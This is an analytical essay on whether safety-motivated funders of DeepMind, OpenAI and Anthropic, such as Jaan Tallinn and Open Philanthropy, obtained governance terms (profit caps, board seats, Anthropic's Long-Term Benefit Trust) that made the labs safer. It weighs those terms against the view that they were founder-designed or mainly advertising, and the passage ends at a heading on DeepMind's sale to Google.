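# Did safety-motivated funders of AI labs buy terms that made the labs safer?

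## What funders can ask for besides a financial return

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, all took early money from people who thought the technology dangerous. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put much of his fortune into reducing risks from AI, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, gave to OpenAI in 2018 and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Safety-motivated funders* are donors and investors, like Tallinn, whose stated reasons for funding a lab include reducing the risks of advanced AI. The labs also have, or once had, features that are rare among startups. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later capped its investors' returns. Anthropic gave a group of trustees with no financial stake the power to choose most of its directors. People who follow the labs disagree about whether the money bought these features and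 whether the features made the labs safer.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the safety-motivated funders. *Commercial investors*, meaning venture firms, companies and public shareholders who invest mainly for financial or strategic return, were willing to fund AI on a far larger scale. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times what the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted it two years before. If commercial investors would have funded the labs anyway, safety-motivated money mostly replaced theirs, and the labs grew about as large and as fast as they would have without it. This is the *replacement argument*. If it holds, the main thing safety-motivated money could have added is its *non-monetary terms*, meaning the conditions attached to it other than price and return.

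Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership that would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it did not base its case for the grant on that.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

A share in a company normally carries two rights. A *cash-flow right* is a claim on the profits, or on the proceeds if somebody buys the company. A *control right* is a power to decide something, such as who sits on the board or whether a sale goes ahead. In an ordinary company the same people hold both. Anthropic wrote in September 2023, when describing its own structure, that only stockholders in such a company can elect, remove or sue directors, and that this pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

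The law allows a company to separate the two. Suppose a company has five directors and 100 ordinary shares, plus one special share that pays nothing but elects three of the five. A foundation buys the special share and a single ordinary one. In a year when the company pays out $10 million, the foundation receives $100,000, or 1%. It also picks the majority of the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. The owners of the other 99 shares collect $9.9 million and have to live with the foundation's choice of directors. (The directors, once in office, owe duties to the company and need not do what the foundation wants.)

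Venture capitalists routinely bargain for control as well as a financial return. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 venture investments in 119 companies, most of them from the late 1990s. The investors typically held about half of the cash-flow rights, but they had a board majority in only 25% of cases. Founders had a majority in 14%, and neither side did in the other 61%. Investors tended to gain control when a company did badly. When it did very well, they kept their cash-flow rights but gave up most of their control. The sample is old and came from 14 venture firms that the researchers already knew, so the percentages may not fit AI labs. But the pattern suggests that venture firms want control mainly as insurance against failure. A funder who worries about dangerous AI is more concerned about a lab that succeeds, so control is worth most to that funder if it lasts,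 or grows, as the company prospers.

Anthropic has separated control from profit about as far as it can. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before listing on the stock market, describes three classes of stock with no claim on profits. Class T belongs to the trustees and elects a majority of the directors. Class F is a single share for the co-founders' joint company, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders. Class E gives employees a vote on a few limited questions.

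### The instruments

A donation to a nonprofit is the simplest arrangement. The donor gets an organisation with a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose, and perhaps some influence for as long as the organisation hopes for another gift. A nonprofit has no owners, so the donor gets no profits and, as a rule, no votes. OpenAI (2015) started this way, with $1 billion in commitments from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years.

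A board seat comes with one vote and a view of what the company is doing. The vote counts for less on a larger board, and the funder may not control the board's size. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was one of four directors when OpenAI (2018) listed its board in February 2018, and thirteen months later the board had eight. An observer seat is weaker because the observer can attend meetings and read the board papers but cannot vote.

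A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Directors of a conventional company in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, may consider other people's interests only so far as this helps stockholders financially, according to *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

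The PBC duty binds directors only loosely. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public cannot sue to enforce the duty, but stockholders can if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Cooley notes that since 2020 a company has no longer needed a supermajority vote to give up PBC status.

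The first Delaware ruling on these duties came only in July 2026. A PBC that needed capital had taken it from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders claimed that the directors had not properly checked the market for a better deal, but the court dismissed their claims. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must get stockholders the best value reasonably available, while directors of a PBC must keep balancing all three interests, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). That reasoning would also help a board that turned down a high offer for the sake of its mission, but in this case it protected directors who had accepted the money.

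A profit cap changes only who receives a lab's profits. Investors collect up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the rest goes elsewhere. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for its first outside investors and assigned the excess to its nonprofit. The hope is that investors have less reason to push a lab towards the very largest profits if they cannot share in them. OpenAI's cap lasted until the company's 2025 restructuring, which allowed unlimited returns (*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*).

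Non-voting stock lets a lab raise money from a large company by giving it a share of the profits but no votes. Anthropic's Class N shares are non-voting, and their owners are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. A partner that also supplies the lab's computers may get the lab to listen even without votes.

Founder supervoting stock gives founders a much larger share of the votes than of the profits. It is common in technology companies and has no special link to safety. Of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Large investors have fought such structures for years but still buy the shares. Founders' control of a lab's votes is therefore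 weak evidence that a safety-motivated funder was involved, and the stock protects whatever the founders want.

A purpose trust, the most unusual of the instruments, manages property for an aim rather than for particular people. Because it has no beneficiaries who could sue, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the Class T stock, is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

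### The deals

Most of the sums and terms below come from the labs' and funders' own announcements. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first round (Anthropic, 2021) and Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor in its second, announced in April 2022. The source for Microsoft's right to a board seat is Kahn (2019), *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Google did not announce what it paid for DeepMind, and press reports of the price varied widely.

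| Year | Lab | Funder | Sum | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind | Google (purchase) | Reports of $400–650 million | An ethics board |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Altman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and others | $1 billion committed | Nonprofit; no return to donors |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Board seat for Karnofsky |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation and others | Not announced | Returns capped at 100 times; nonprofit control |
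| July 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion | Capped return, level undisclosed; right to a nonprofit board seat, not yet used |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Early version of the trust in the investment documents |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Bankman-Fried (lead) and others | $580 million | None announced |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Spark Capital (lead) and others | $450 million | Class T stock for the trust; a director for investors |

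### When a term counts as safety bought with the money

Money and terms came together in most of these deals, but that does not show that the money bought the terms. A term counts as safety that a funder bought only if four conditions are met.

1. The funder's money obtained it. If the founders had already settled on the term and would have put it in any contract, the funder only signed.
2. Other capital would have refused it. If a venture firm would have accepted the same clause, the lab would have had it anyway.
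3. It survived pressure from later investors, business partners or the lab's own managers, once they had reason to want it gone.
4. It changed a decision for the better. The lab delayed a risky release, say, or paid for safety work that it would otherwise have cut.

A funder's influence is not always easy to judge. If founders already want a trust and an investor doesn't object, the investor has allowed the trust but hasn't pushed for it. That permission still matters if every other investor would have refused. A power can also matter even if nobody uses it, because managers who know that a board could dismiss them may behave differently. This kind of influence is easy to claim, but it leaves little trace, so such claims are hard to check.

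The conditions on this list are hard to meet together, as an example with invented numbers shows. In it, there is a 40% chance that the funder's money secured the term. If it did, there is a 50% chance that other investors would have refused it. Given both, there is a 50% chance that the term survived, and given all three, a 40% chance that it improved a decision that mattered. None of these guesses is pessimistic, but the chance of meeting all four conditions is only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or one in 25. Even if every figure were 70%, the chance would be about 24%.

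The conditions are not independent, so each chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions held. Strong clauses are the kind that commercial investors refuse at the start and try to remove later. Weak clauses survive easily because nobody objected to them. Estimating the chance of refusal from strong clauses and the chance of survival from weak ones therefore gives too high an answer.

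A 4% chance may still be worth paying for. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that, in this field, it was generally willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the better decision would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, a 4% chance of that cut would save 320,000 lives on average, so $30 million would come to less than $100 per life.

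The same arithmetic applies to harm. If the money also made a lab faster, and the speed was certain to raise the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives and the grant would have done more harm than good. The replacement argument shrinks that loss too, because a funder did not speed anything up if its money only displaced other money that would have arrived at the same time.

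## The case that safety-motivated money bought real limits on the labs

The funders who defend these deals seldom rest their case on the money itself. What they say they wanted was influence inside the labs.

### A partnership with OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wanted close involvement with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It believed such labs would be essential to giving safety researchers a good place to work and to making their field respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on the risks. The foundation found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and a close relationship,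 unlike a bet on one line of research, could adapt to events.

The grant gave Karnofsky a vote and, with one other director, responsibility for overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), close study of future policy problems and good basic research. The foundation would later ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or had changed the foundation's own thinking. The grant could meet the second criterion without changing OpenAI at all.

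The foundation's own account gives reason to doubt how much the grant bought. It described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its values, so they might have done some of what Karnofsky wanted anyway. He also shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were technical advisers to the foundation, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He could have advised OpenAI without a $30 million grant, though he could not have voted on its board.

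Karnofsky defended the grant on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released in January 2023, after the host asked whether some of the foundation's giving might do harm. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and "set some important precedents", and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He judged the grant separately from the lab, saying that much of its purpose had been to take part in early decisions at a crucial time for OpenAI's governance. This fits his earlier remark in the interview that he was less keen than many people on picking a favourite lab and helping it race ahead. But he named no decision that had come out differently because of the seat, which is the evidence the foundation had said it would look for.

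### A concerned voice among the investors

Tallinn has explained his investments in similar terms. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said that he invested in AI research companies to influence what happened inside them, and "not to make money". He hoped that his reputation would give him access. His involvement with DeepMind began when he approached Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, at a conference. He later joined DeepMind's board, and then found other AI companies easier to get into.

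He worried about speeding the labs up, so he tried to keep his stakes just large enough to have a voice. On the podcast Manifold he said he also wanted to "displace investors that do not care". The replacement argument then becomes a defence of his investments, because if his money only replaces somebody else's, the lab grows no faster and has one more shareholder worried about safety.

The defence holds only if the money is replaceable, since otherwise it speeds the lab up, and if a small shareholder can influence the lab. A small stake carries few votes, so the influence must come from persuasion or from terms that the investor negotiates at the start. Tallinn had a better chance than most to negotiate terms at Anthropic, because he was the lead investor in a round, and lead investors usually negotiate for the others. As for persuasion, when the host of Manifold asked whether he went to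 Anthropic's offices and told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try because it wouldn't work.

By April 2023 he was saying of his own strategy that "Plan A failed" (Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023). He thought people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided steps that would deal with the problem. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had been ambivalent about Anthropic from the start, since one more lab meant more competition, yet he still called it far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. These opinions are compatible, because a concerned investor may end up with a more careful lab and still have no way to make it stop.

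### Directors chosen by people with no stake

A voice of this kind lasts only as long as the lab wants to listen. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wanted something more durable. Morley and colleagues start from the founders' belief that laws and norms do not yet constrain AI companies the way they constrain the makers of other powerful technologies. Anthropic's first step was to become a PBC. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its September 2023 announcement, explains why the company wanted more.

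The explanation is based on externalities, the effects of a deal on people who had no part in it. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they get. The general public has no contract with an AI lab, so it cannot demand compensation for the risks it bears. The larger those risks are, the less Anthropic expects the ordinary rules of corporate governance to protect outsiders. PBC status lets directors consider outsiders' interests but does not make them accountable to outsiders. Stockholders still elect the board, so a director who always put profit first would probably keep the job.

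Anthropic's remedy was the trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder". A director deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model then answers partly to trustees who lose no money if the model is late. But trustees with nothing to gain may also do very little, and the public cannot vote them out, because the trustees appoint their own successors.

The lawyers trace the trust to the founders' commitment to social good and do not credit any investor with the idea. But investors had to consent to it, which meant giving up most of the say in who runs the company that buyers of a large stake normally expect. The case for the safety-motivated funders is that they consented early, when it mattered, and that the trust later affected the lab's conduct.

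### Early terms as precedents

In April 2022 Karnofsky, in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, called the choice of a governance system in some sense a "one-time thing", because any later change has to go through the rules already in place. A company's first investors therefore help decide whether opponents of a clause must gather the votes to remove it or supporters must gather the votes to add it. Founders of later labs may also copy a structure that has already attracted money.

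If early terms set precedents, clauses from a lab's first funding documents should reappear in its later charters, at least as strong. Later investors with much more money should mostly accept the existing terms. A clause that got weaker with each funding round would count against the idea.

The main objection is that old rules restrain only people who lack the power to change them. A lab that needs billions of dollars for computers will struggle to turn away an investor who wants the charter rewritten first. Existing shareholders may want the same rewrite if it raises the value of their stock. Anthropic itself allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change its trust without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a design that turned out badly.

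### The price of control

Karnofsky also thought that governance gets harder to redesign as more people acquire a stake in it. He had talked to the heads of more than three organisations that were considering unusual structures because shareholder control did not suit the stakes of their work. But a nonprofit might struggle to raise money, and founders with permanent control would be running something close to a dictatorship. He had often seen organisations put together the best system they could and hope to work out the rest later. He thought this was reasonable given how little anyone knew about the options, but it made him nervous.

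Timing matters because the cost of a controlling trust grows with the lab's value. As an invented example, suppose investors expect a trust to cost them 2% of a lab's value, because it might one day turn down profitable business. In a lab worth $500 million, that is $10 million, which one rich funder could cover by paying more than the going price for its shares. In a lab worth $500 billion, it is $10 billion, which few philanthropists could cover. The percentage may also rise, because by then the lab may be earning money from the kind of product that a trust would hold back.

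It can be easier to get investors to give up control if the change takes effect years later. Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a committee, the forerunner of the trust, that was not due to elect its first director until 2023. The first investors therefore accepted a loss of control that was still years away. The trust that replaced the committee was to gain its board seats in stages. Anthropic gave a different reason for the delay, saying that young companies often work best with simple governance and need more checks as their effects on society grow.

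If control is cheap early and expensive later, we would expect labs to have obtained their strongest terms in their first funding rounds without selling their shares for much less. We would also expect later attempts to add equally strong terms to have failed or been very expensive.

But the less investors had to give up by accepting a clause, the less credit the funders can take for it, because a venture firm might have signed it too. The funders made a difference only if the clause required them to give up something that commercial investors would not. Kaplan and Stromberg found that venture firms give up most of their control when a company does very well, which suggests that some might have agreed. But founders who gain control in those deals usually own a lot of stock and want it to rise, whereas the trustees own no stock that would earn them money. A venture firm could therefore accept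 control by founders and still refuse control by trustees.

### Investors who can wait

Tallinn's pitch to founders gives one reason a safety-motivated investor might accept what a venture firm would refuse. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he invests his own money and has no boss, so he can give up profits if that does some good. Venture capitalists find this harder because they answer to the people whose money they manage. If founders felt uneasy about a defence contract, for example, he would side with them rather than push them to sign. He said founders usually liked this.

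An investor with that freedom can also agree to a structure that a fund manager would struggle to explain to clients. The clearest evidence would be founders who had offers from both kinds of investor and took the patient money, even at a lower price, when the venture firms asked them to drop the structure.

Patient investors and unusual structures turn up in the same labs, but that proves much less. Founders who want a trust will look for investors who don't mind one, so the two would go together even if the investors had no effect. Tallinn's promise to back uneasy founders would protect them from other shareholders, but it would do nothing to restrain founders who feel no unease. An investor who plans to give the proceeds away also has a reason to want the lab to grow, because a higher share price means more to give.

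### Powers that nobody uses

These arrangements would mostly work out of sight. Anthropic intended its trust for extreme situations, such as a rush to be first to market with a model that might carry catastrophic risks, and did not expect it to step into day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The rest of the time, the trust would have influence because the directors knew they answered to the trustees. Karnofsky, in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, described good board members in much the same way. They may nod along quietly for years, but they must be ready to replace the chief executive if the mission requires it.

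The threat of dismissal can restrain a chief executive even if the board never votes on it. Suppose that an executive would gain 10 points from releasing a model early and lose 200 from being dismissed. A 5% chance of dismissal cancels the gain, because 0.05 × 200 = 10, so an executive who thinks the chance is higher will wait. The effect is weaker if the executive thinks that the board isn't paying attention, or that it would have to reverse a dismissal, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

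Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect nonprofit boards to be inattentive. Directors have great power but spend only a few hours a year on the role. It is often unclear which of them is responsible for what, and only the other directors can remove them. When a board ought to act, its members may not know that anything is wrong. He guessed that about half of his points also applied to company boards. He also complained that many nonprofits fill their boards with famous people and big donors, though he had himself joined OpenAI's board as part of a $30 million grant. He would at least have learned more from weekly visits than most outside directors know.

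In his essay on ideal governance, Karnofsky thought that an organisation's formal documents could have a large effect on who has influence in practice. He accepted, though, that informal habits can make an organisation run quite differently from what its documents describe.

If a board has never intervened, its voting record doesn't show whether it was unwilling to or never needed to. To find out, one would have to look at what managers did beforehand. Managers who took the threat of intervention seriously would bring a risky release to the directors before settling on it, and would sometimes change their plans in advance. Their behaviour should also change when the power to intervene takes effect, for instance when trustees gain the right to choose most of the board, even if the trustees then keep every director.

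## The case that the terms came from founders and mainly helped the labs

Sceptics doubt that the funders bought much. They argue that the founders already cared about safety, wrote the unusual terms themselves and could have imposed them on any investor. They also argue that the terms worked as advertising, which helped the labs grow by winning the trust of researchers, customers, officials and investors.

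### Founders who wrote their own rules

Anthropic presents its trust as its own work. It wrote in its 2023 announcement that it "set out to design" the structure, and it told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026) that "we created" the trust. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) also credits the founders, who were worried about safety when they left OpenAI. OpenAI had already been a nonprofit for more than a year when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so the grant cannot have bought the nonprofit form and at most bought a seat on the board.

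The founders also didn't need a funder to give them the idea of control by a nonprofit or trust. Nonprofits or charitable trusts already controlled the brewer Carlsberg, the Guardian newspaper and the chocolate maker Hershey. Still, founders have a reason to take credit for a structure that people admire, and public accounts might leave out an investor who pressed for a clause in private.

The argument also depends on the founders having had enough bargaining power to insist on their terms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) says that venture firms usually get preferred shares, board seats and a say in hiring and firing managers. A company in trouble gives up more. One struggling cloud-security startup raised $8 million at a valuation of $10 million, and the new investors took 60% of the votes and control of the board. Investors competed to fund the leading AI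 startups, by contrast, and some backed several rival labs at once because they couldn't tell which would win. A founder in that market can tell a venture firm to accept the trust or let another investor take its place.

But Fan and Nguyen say the scramble began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had already capped its investors' returns in 2019, and an early version of Anthropic's trust was in the company's 2021 investment documents. The founders may well have had plenty of offers in those years too, but a rush of money in 2023 is poor evidence that they did.

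A founder can refuse one investor's demands only if another investor is available. If that other investor was Tallinn, his money strengthened the founders' bargaining position even if he never asked for a trust. The first group of sceptics would have to show that ordinary venture firms would also have invested on the same terms.

If the terms did come from founders, they may still be valuable, but a funder who wants good terms should look for good founders and spend less effort negotiating clauses. This is a problem for philanthropists because founders who can dictate terms to anyone need philanthropic money least, so funding them mostly replaces somebody else's investment.

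### What OpenAI got for a board seat

The view that Open Philanthropy's grant served as advertising for OpenAI is almost as old as the grant. Some people thought the foundation had got its board seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued instead that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat for something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. He called the important part of the deal "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants put together, so anyone who looked to the foundation for guidance would notice it.

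In the comments, one reader objected that OpenAI was fully funded, with famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a foundation to make it legitimate. Another couldn't think of anyone who had decided that OpenAI must be serious about safety because Open Philanthropy was working with it. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the field than about newcomers arriving a year later. A newcomer, he said, would see OpenAI among the foundation's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If other safety groups that depended on the foundation also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer would mistake their silence for a consensus.

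A third reader pointed out that pledged money has not necessarily been received, so $30 million might have mattered a good deal to OpenAI. Hoffman replied that this would make the grant worse, because he thought OpenAI's mission increased the danger from AI and a grant large enough to matter would have helped it expand.

His argument implies that the foundation gave up more than the grant money in either case. If the grant was small to OpenAI, the foundation also traded on its reputation, and if it was large, the foundation also sped OpenAI up. Counting that speedup as a harm depends on his low opinion of OpenAI. Someone who thought, as Karnofsky did, that OpenAI was more careful than the company that would otherwise have taken its place could welcome its growth.

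Hoffman also distinguished advising OpenAI from sitting on its board. He would have seen no large hidden downside if OpenAI had only asked Karnofsky for advice. In his view, the donation and board seat made it a transaction in which the foundation lent its name and gained some control over OpenAI's direction. But Hoffman inferred this exchange from the size of the grant, and he offered no example of a researcher or donor whom the grant had persuaded. One commenter who broadly accepted his reading was undecided about whether the effect was bad. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to become a respectable field, and being associated with a famous lab may have helped.

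### Trust where nobody can check

The economic theory behind the advertising view comes from Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar who asked in 1980 why nonprofit businesses exist. Hwang and Lund summarise his answer, known as contract failure. In some markets buyers cannot judge what they are getting, so a firm with owners can cut quality without the buyer noticing and keep the savings as profit. For example, a patient in an emergency cannot shop around, and parents may struggle to judge a college education.

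A nonprofit can earn a profit, but the law bars it from paying that profit to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain less by cheating buyers, and buyers who know this have a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

The safety of an AI lab is similarly hard to check. A bank can test whether a model writes good code, but it can't test whether the lab will hold back a dangerous model three years from now. Neither can a researcher choosing where to work or an official deciding how strictly to regulate. A rule that stops the lab's leaders from profiting from a reckless release would give all three some reassurance.

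Ira Mark Ellman argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that contract failure is a problem for donors and that Hansmann was wrong to extend it to customers. Donors to an early AI lab fit that account well, since they pay for benefits to the world that they cannot measure. Hwang and Lund object that nonprofits also run breweries and clothing companies, whose products anyone can judge. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It also rejects the central step in Hansmann's argument, which compares what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating.

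The theory also fits today's labs less well than it fits a hospital. OpenAI capped investors' profits, but at 100 times their money, which left them plenty to gain. Anthropic's stockholders have no cap. Morley and colleagues write that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting investors profit. Only the trustees in that structure resemble Hansmann's managers, because only they have no stake. Outsiders who trust Anthropic for this reason are relying on the trustees to act and on their directors to prevail over people who do have a stake.

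Hwang and Lund argue that nonprofit control is useful mainly because of its effect on employees. They say people work harder, and often for less money, when they believe in an organisation's purpose. Employees have to see the purpose as authentic rather than as marketing, and a company can show that it is authentic by giving up profit. Patagonia, the clothing company, has expanded its repair and second-hand business although this reduces sales of new clothes. Among other evidence, Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which companies with a clear purpose did better financially. That is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to convince their staff that the work has a point.

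### When a promise is believable

Giving up profit persuades people because it is a *costly signal*, an action that would hurt an insincere firm. Any lab can say that it puts safety first, but a careless lab would not want to give outsiders the power to block its most profitable product.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 points to any lab, because it makes hiring easier and officials friendlier. A careful lab loses only 4 points by adopting a binding trust, since it would have held back most risky products anyway, while a careless lab loses 25. The careful lab therefore gains 6 points overall and the careless lab loses 15. Only the careful lab adopts the trust, so outsiders are right to infer that a lab with one is careful.

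Now suppose both labs privately expect the trust to hold only 30% of the time when it is tested. The careless lab's expected loss falls to 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, less than the 10 it gains, so it adopts the trust too. In this example, a trust distinguishes the two labs only if it is more than 40% likely to hold. If a good reputation were worth 20 points, the trust would have to be more than 80% likely to hold, so the labs that gain most from looking safe need the strongest terms to be believed.

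The labs also know more than outsiders about whether a term will hold. If outsiders think it is 90% likely to hold but the founders know a way around it, the founders gain the reputation while giving up less than outsiders think. Founders may also sign in good faith when their lab has nothing to sell, and learn how much the promise requires them to give up only years later, when they have a product to hold back.

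OpenAI publicised its terms widely. In 2023 Sam Altman toured the world warning about AI and presented the nonprofit's control of the company as a safeguard, according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023). "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June. The board fired him in November, but he was back within five days. Altman may have believed what he said in June, but officials who were reassured by it had relied on a power much weaker than it sounded.

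A lab also has to describe the same term to people who want opposite things from it. A researcher worried about safety wants to hear that the trust could cost the company a fortune, while a share buyer wants to hear that it won't. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus leaned towards the share buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the company claimed a great mission while trying to sound normal, and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would make it less likely to hold. These voting rules are better evidence of the company's intentions than the prospectus's tone, which is weak evidence because so much of the text is conventional.

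### Terms that recruit and terms that bind

A term that attracts people can also restrain the lab. If Hwang and Lund are right, the two effects go together, because employees believe in a purpose that visibly costs the company money. Staff who joined for the mission can help enforce it by objecting or leaving when the lab departs from it. But they do not always side with a safety-minded board. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back.

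Evidence that a term helped a lab hire doesn't show that the term was empty. The bad case is a term that attracts careful people but doesn't bind the lab. Such a term makes the lab harder to judge, and it makes the lab stronger through the work of people who joined because of a protection that doesn't exist.

A weak term does more harm if governments rely on it. Tallinn, who had invested in labs partly to influence them, raised this worry after the crisis at OpenAI. He said the crisis showed how fragile voluntary schemes were when they rested on the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". He did not say that such terms were useless, and he admitted that he was still confused about what had happened. Even a useful term can be a poor substitute for a law. Within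 days of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow AI down will need government regulation to do it.

Other critics distrust the whole subject of safety. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding the public with warnings about possible future dangers. On that view, a safety trust would be more publicity. But Kayser-Bril is criticizing talk about risk, which requires a company to give up little. His argument doesn't explain why founders who wanted only publicity would let outsiders choose most of the directors, unless they expected to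 be able to take that power back.

### Whether it is good for a trusted lab to grow

Defenders of the terms argue that even if they mainly helped careful labs recruit, they could still have improved safety. If the recruits would otherwise have worked for less careful rivals, the people building the most advanced systems now work under better rules on average. Fan and Nguyen describe labs competing for the same small group of specialists, which suggests that many of the recruits would have gone to such rivals.

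A reputation for safety may also bring in people who would never have joined an ordinary AI company. If a trusted lab hires 70 researchers from rivals and 30 from universities, the industry grows by 30. If only 30 of the 100 come from rivals, the industry grows by 70, and AI may advance faster than it would have without the trusted lab. Rivals may then spend more to keep up. The newcomers could still do more good than harm if most of them worked on safety, but a company can also use their discoveries to build better products.

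Anthropic's growth illustrates the objection. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. He found that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed, and that it would not slow development on its own because it thought a slowdown had to cover the whole industry. A careful lab may have good reasons to think so, but if it always has to keep pace with the others, the benefit of having it at the front must come from how it behaves there, such as how it tests its models or what it is willing to delay.

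### Where the three views part

The two views can overlap. Founders may have written a term that only a patient investor would accept, and that term may have both restrained the lab and helped it hire. But in their pure forms, the two views lead to different expectations.

| Point in dispute | Funders bought real limits | Founders supplied the terms | The terms were mainly advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
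| Who asked for each term | A funder made it a condition | Founders had planned it before the money came | Founders proposed it and publicised it |
| How commercial investors responded | They refused it or wanted a lower price | They accepted it to get into the deal | They accepted it because they expected it to cost little |
| Who can override it | Nobody, without the consent of the people it empowers | The founders, if they kept a way out | Insiders, in ways that few outsiders notice |
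| What happened when it became expensive | It held against investors and managers | It lasted while the founders supported it | The lab weakened it and kept the reputation |
| How it affected staff | It attracted people who then helped to enforce it | People came for the founders and would have come anyway | It attracted people but gave them little protection |
| How the lab behaved | It delayed a release or kept safety work that managers would have cut | It was careful, and would have been without the term | It was no more careful than its rivals |

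## Who asked for each term: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it made the lab two unusual promises. DeepMind's earlier investors included two venture firms, Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, as well as Tallinn and Elon Musk, who worried about where AI was heading. The investors' influence as shareholders ended with the sale, so a safety term could last only if Google agreed to it.

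### DeepMind's conditions for the sale

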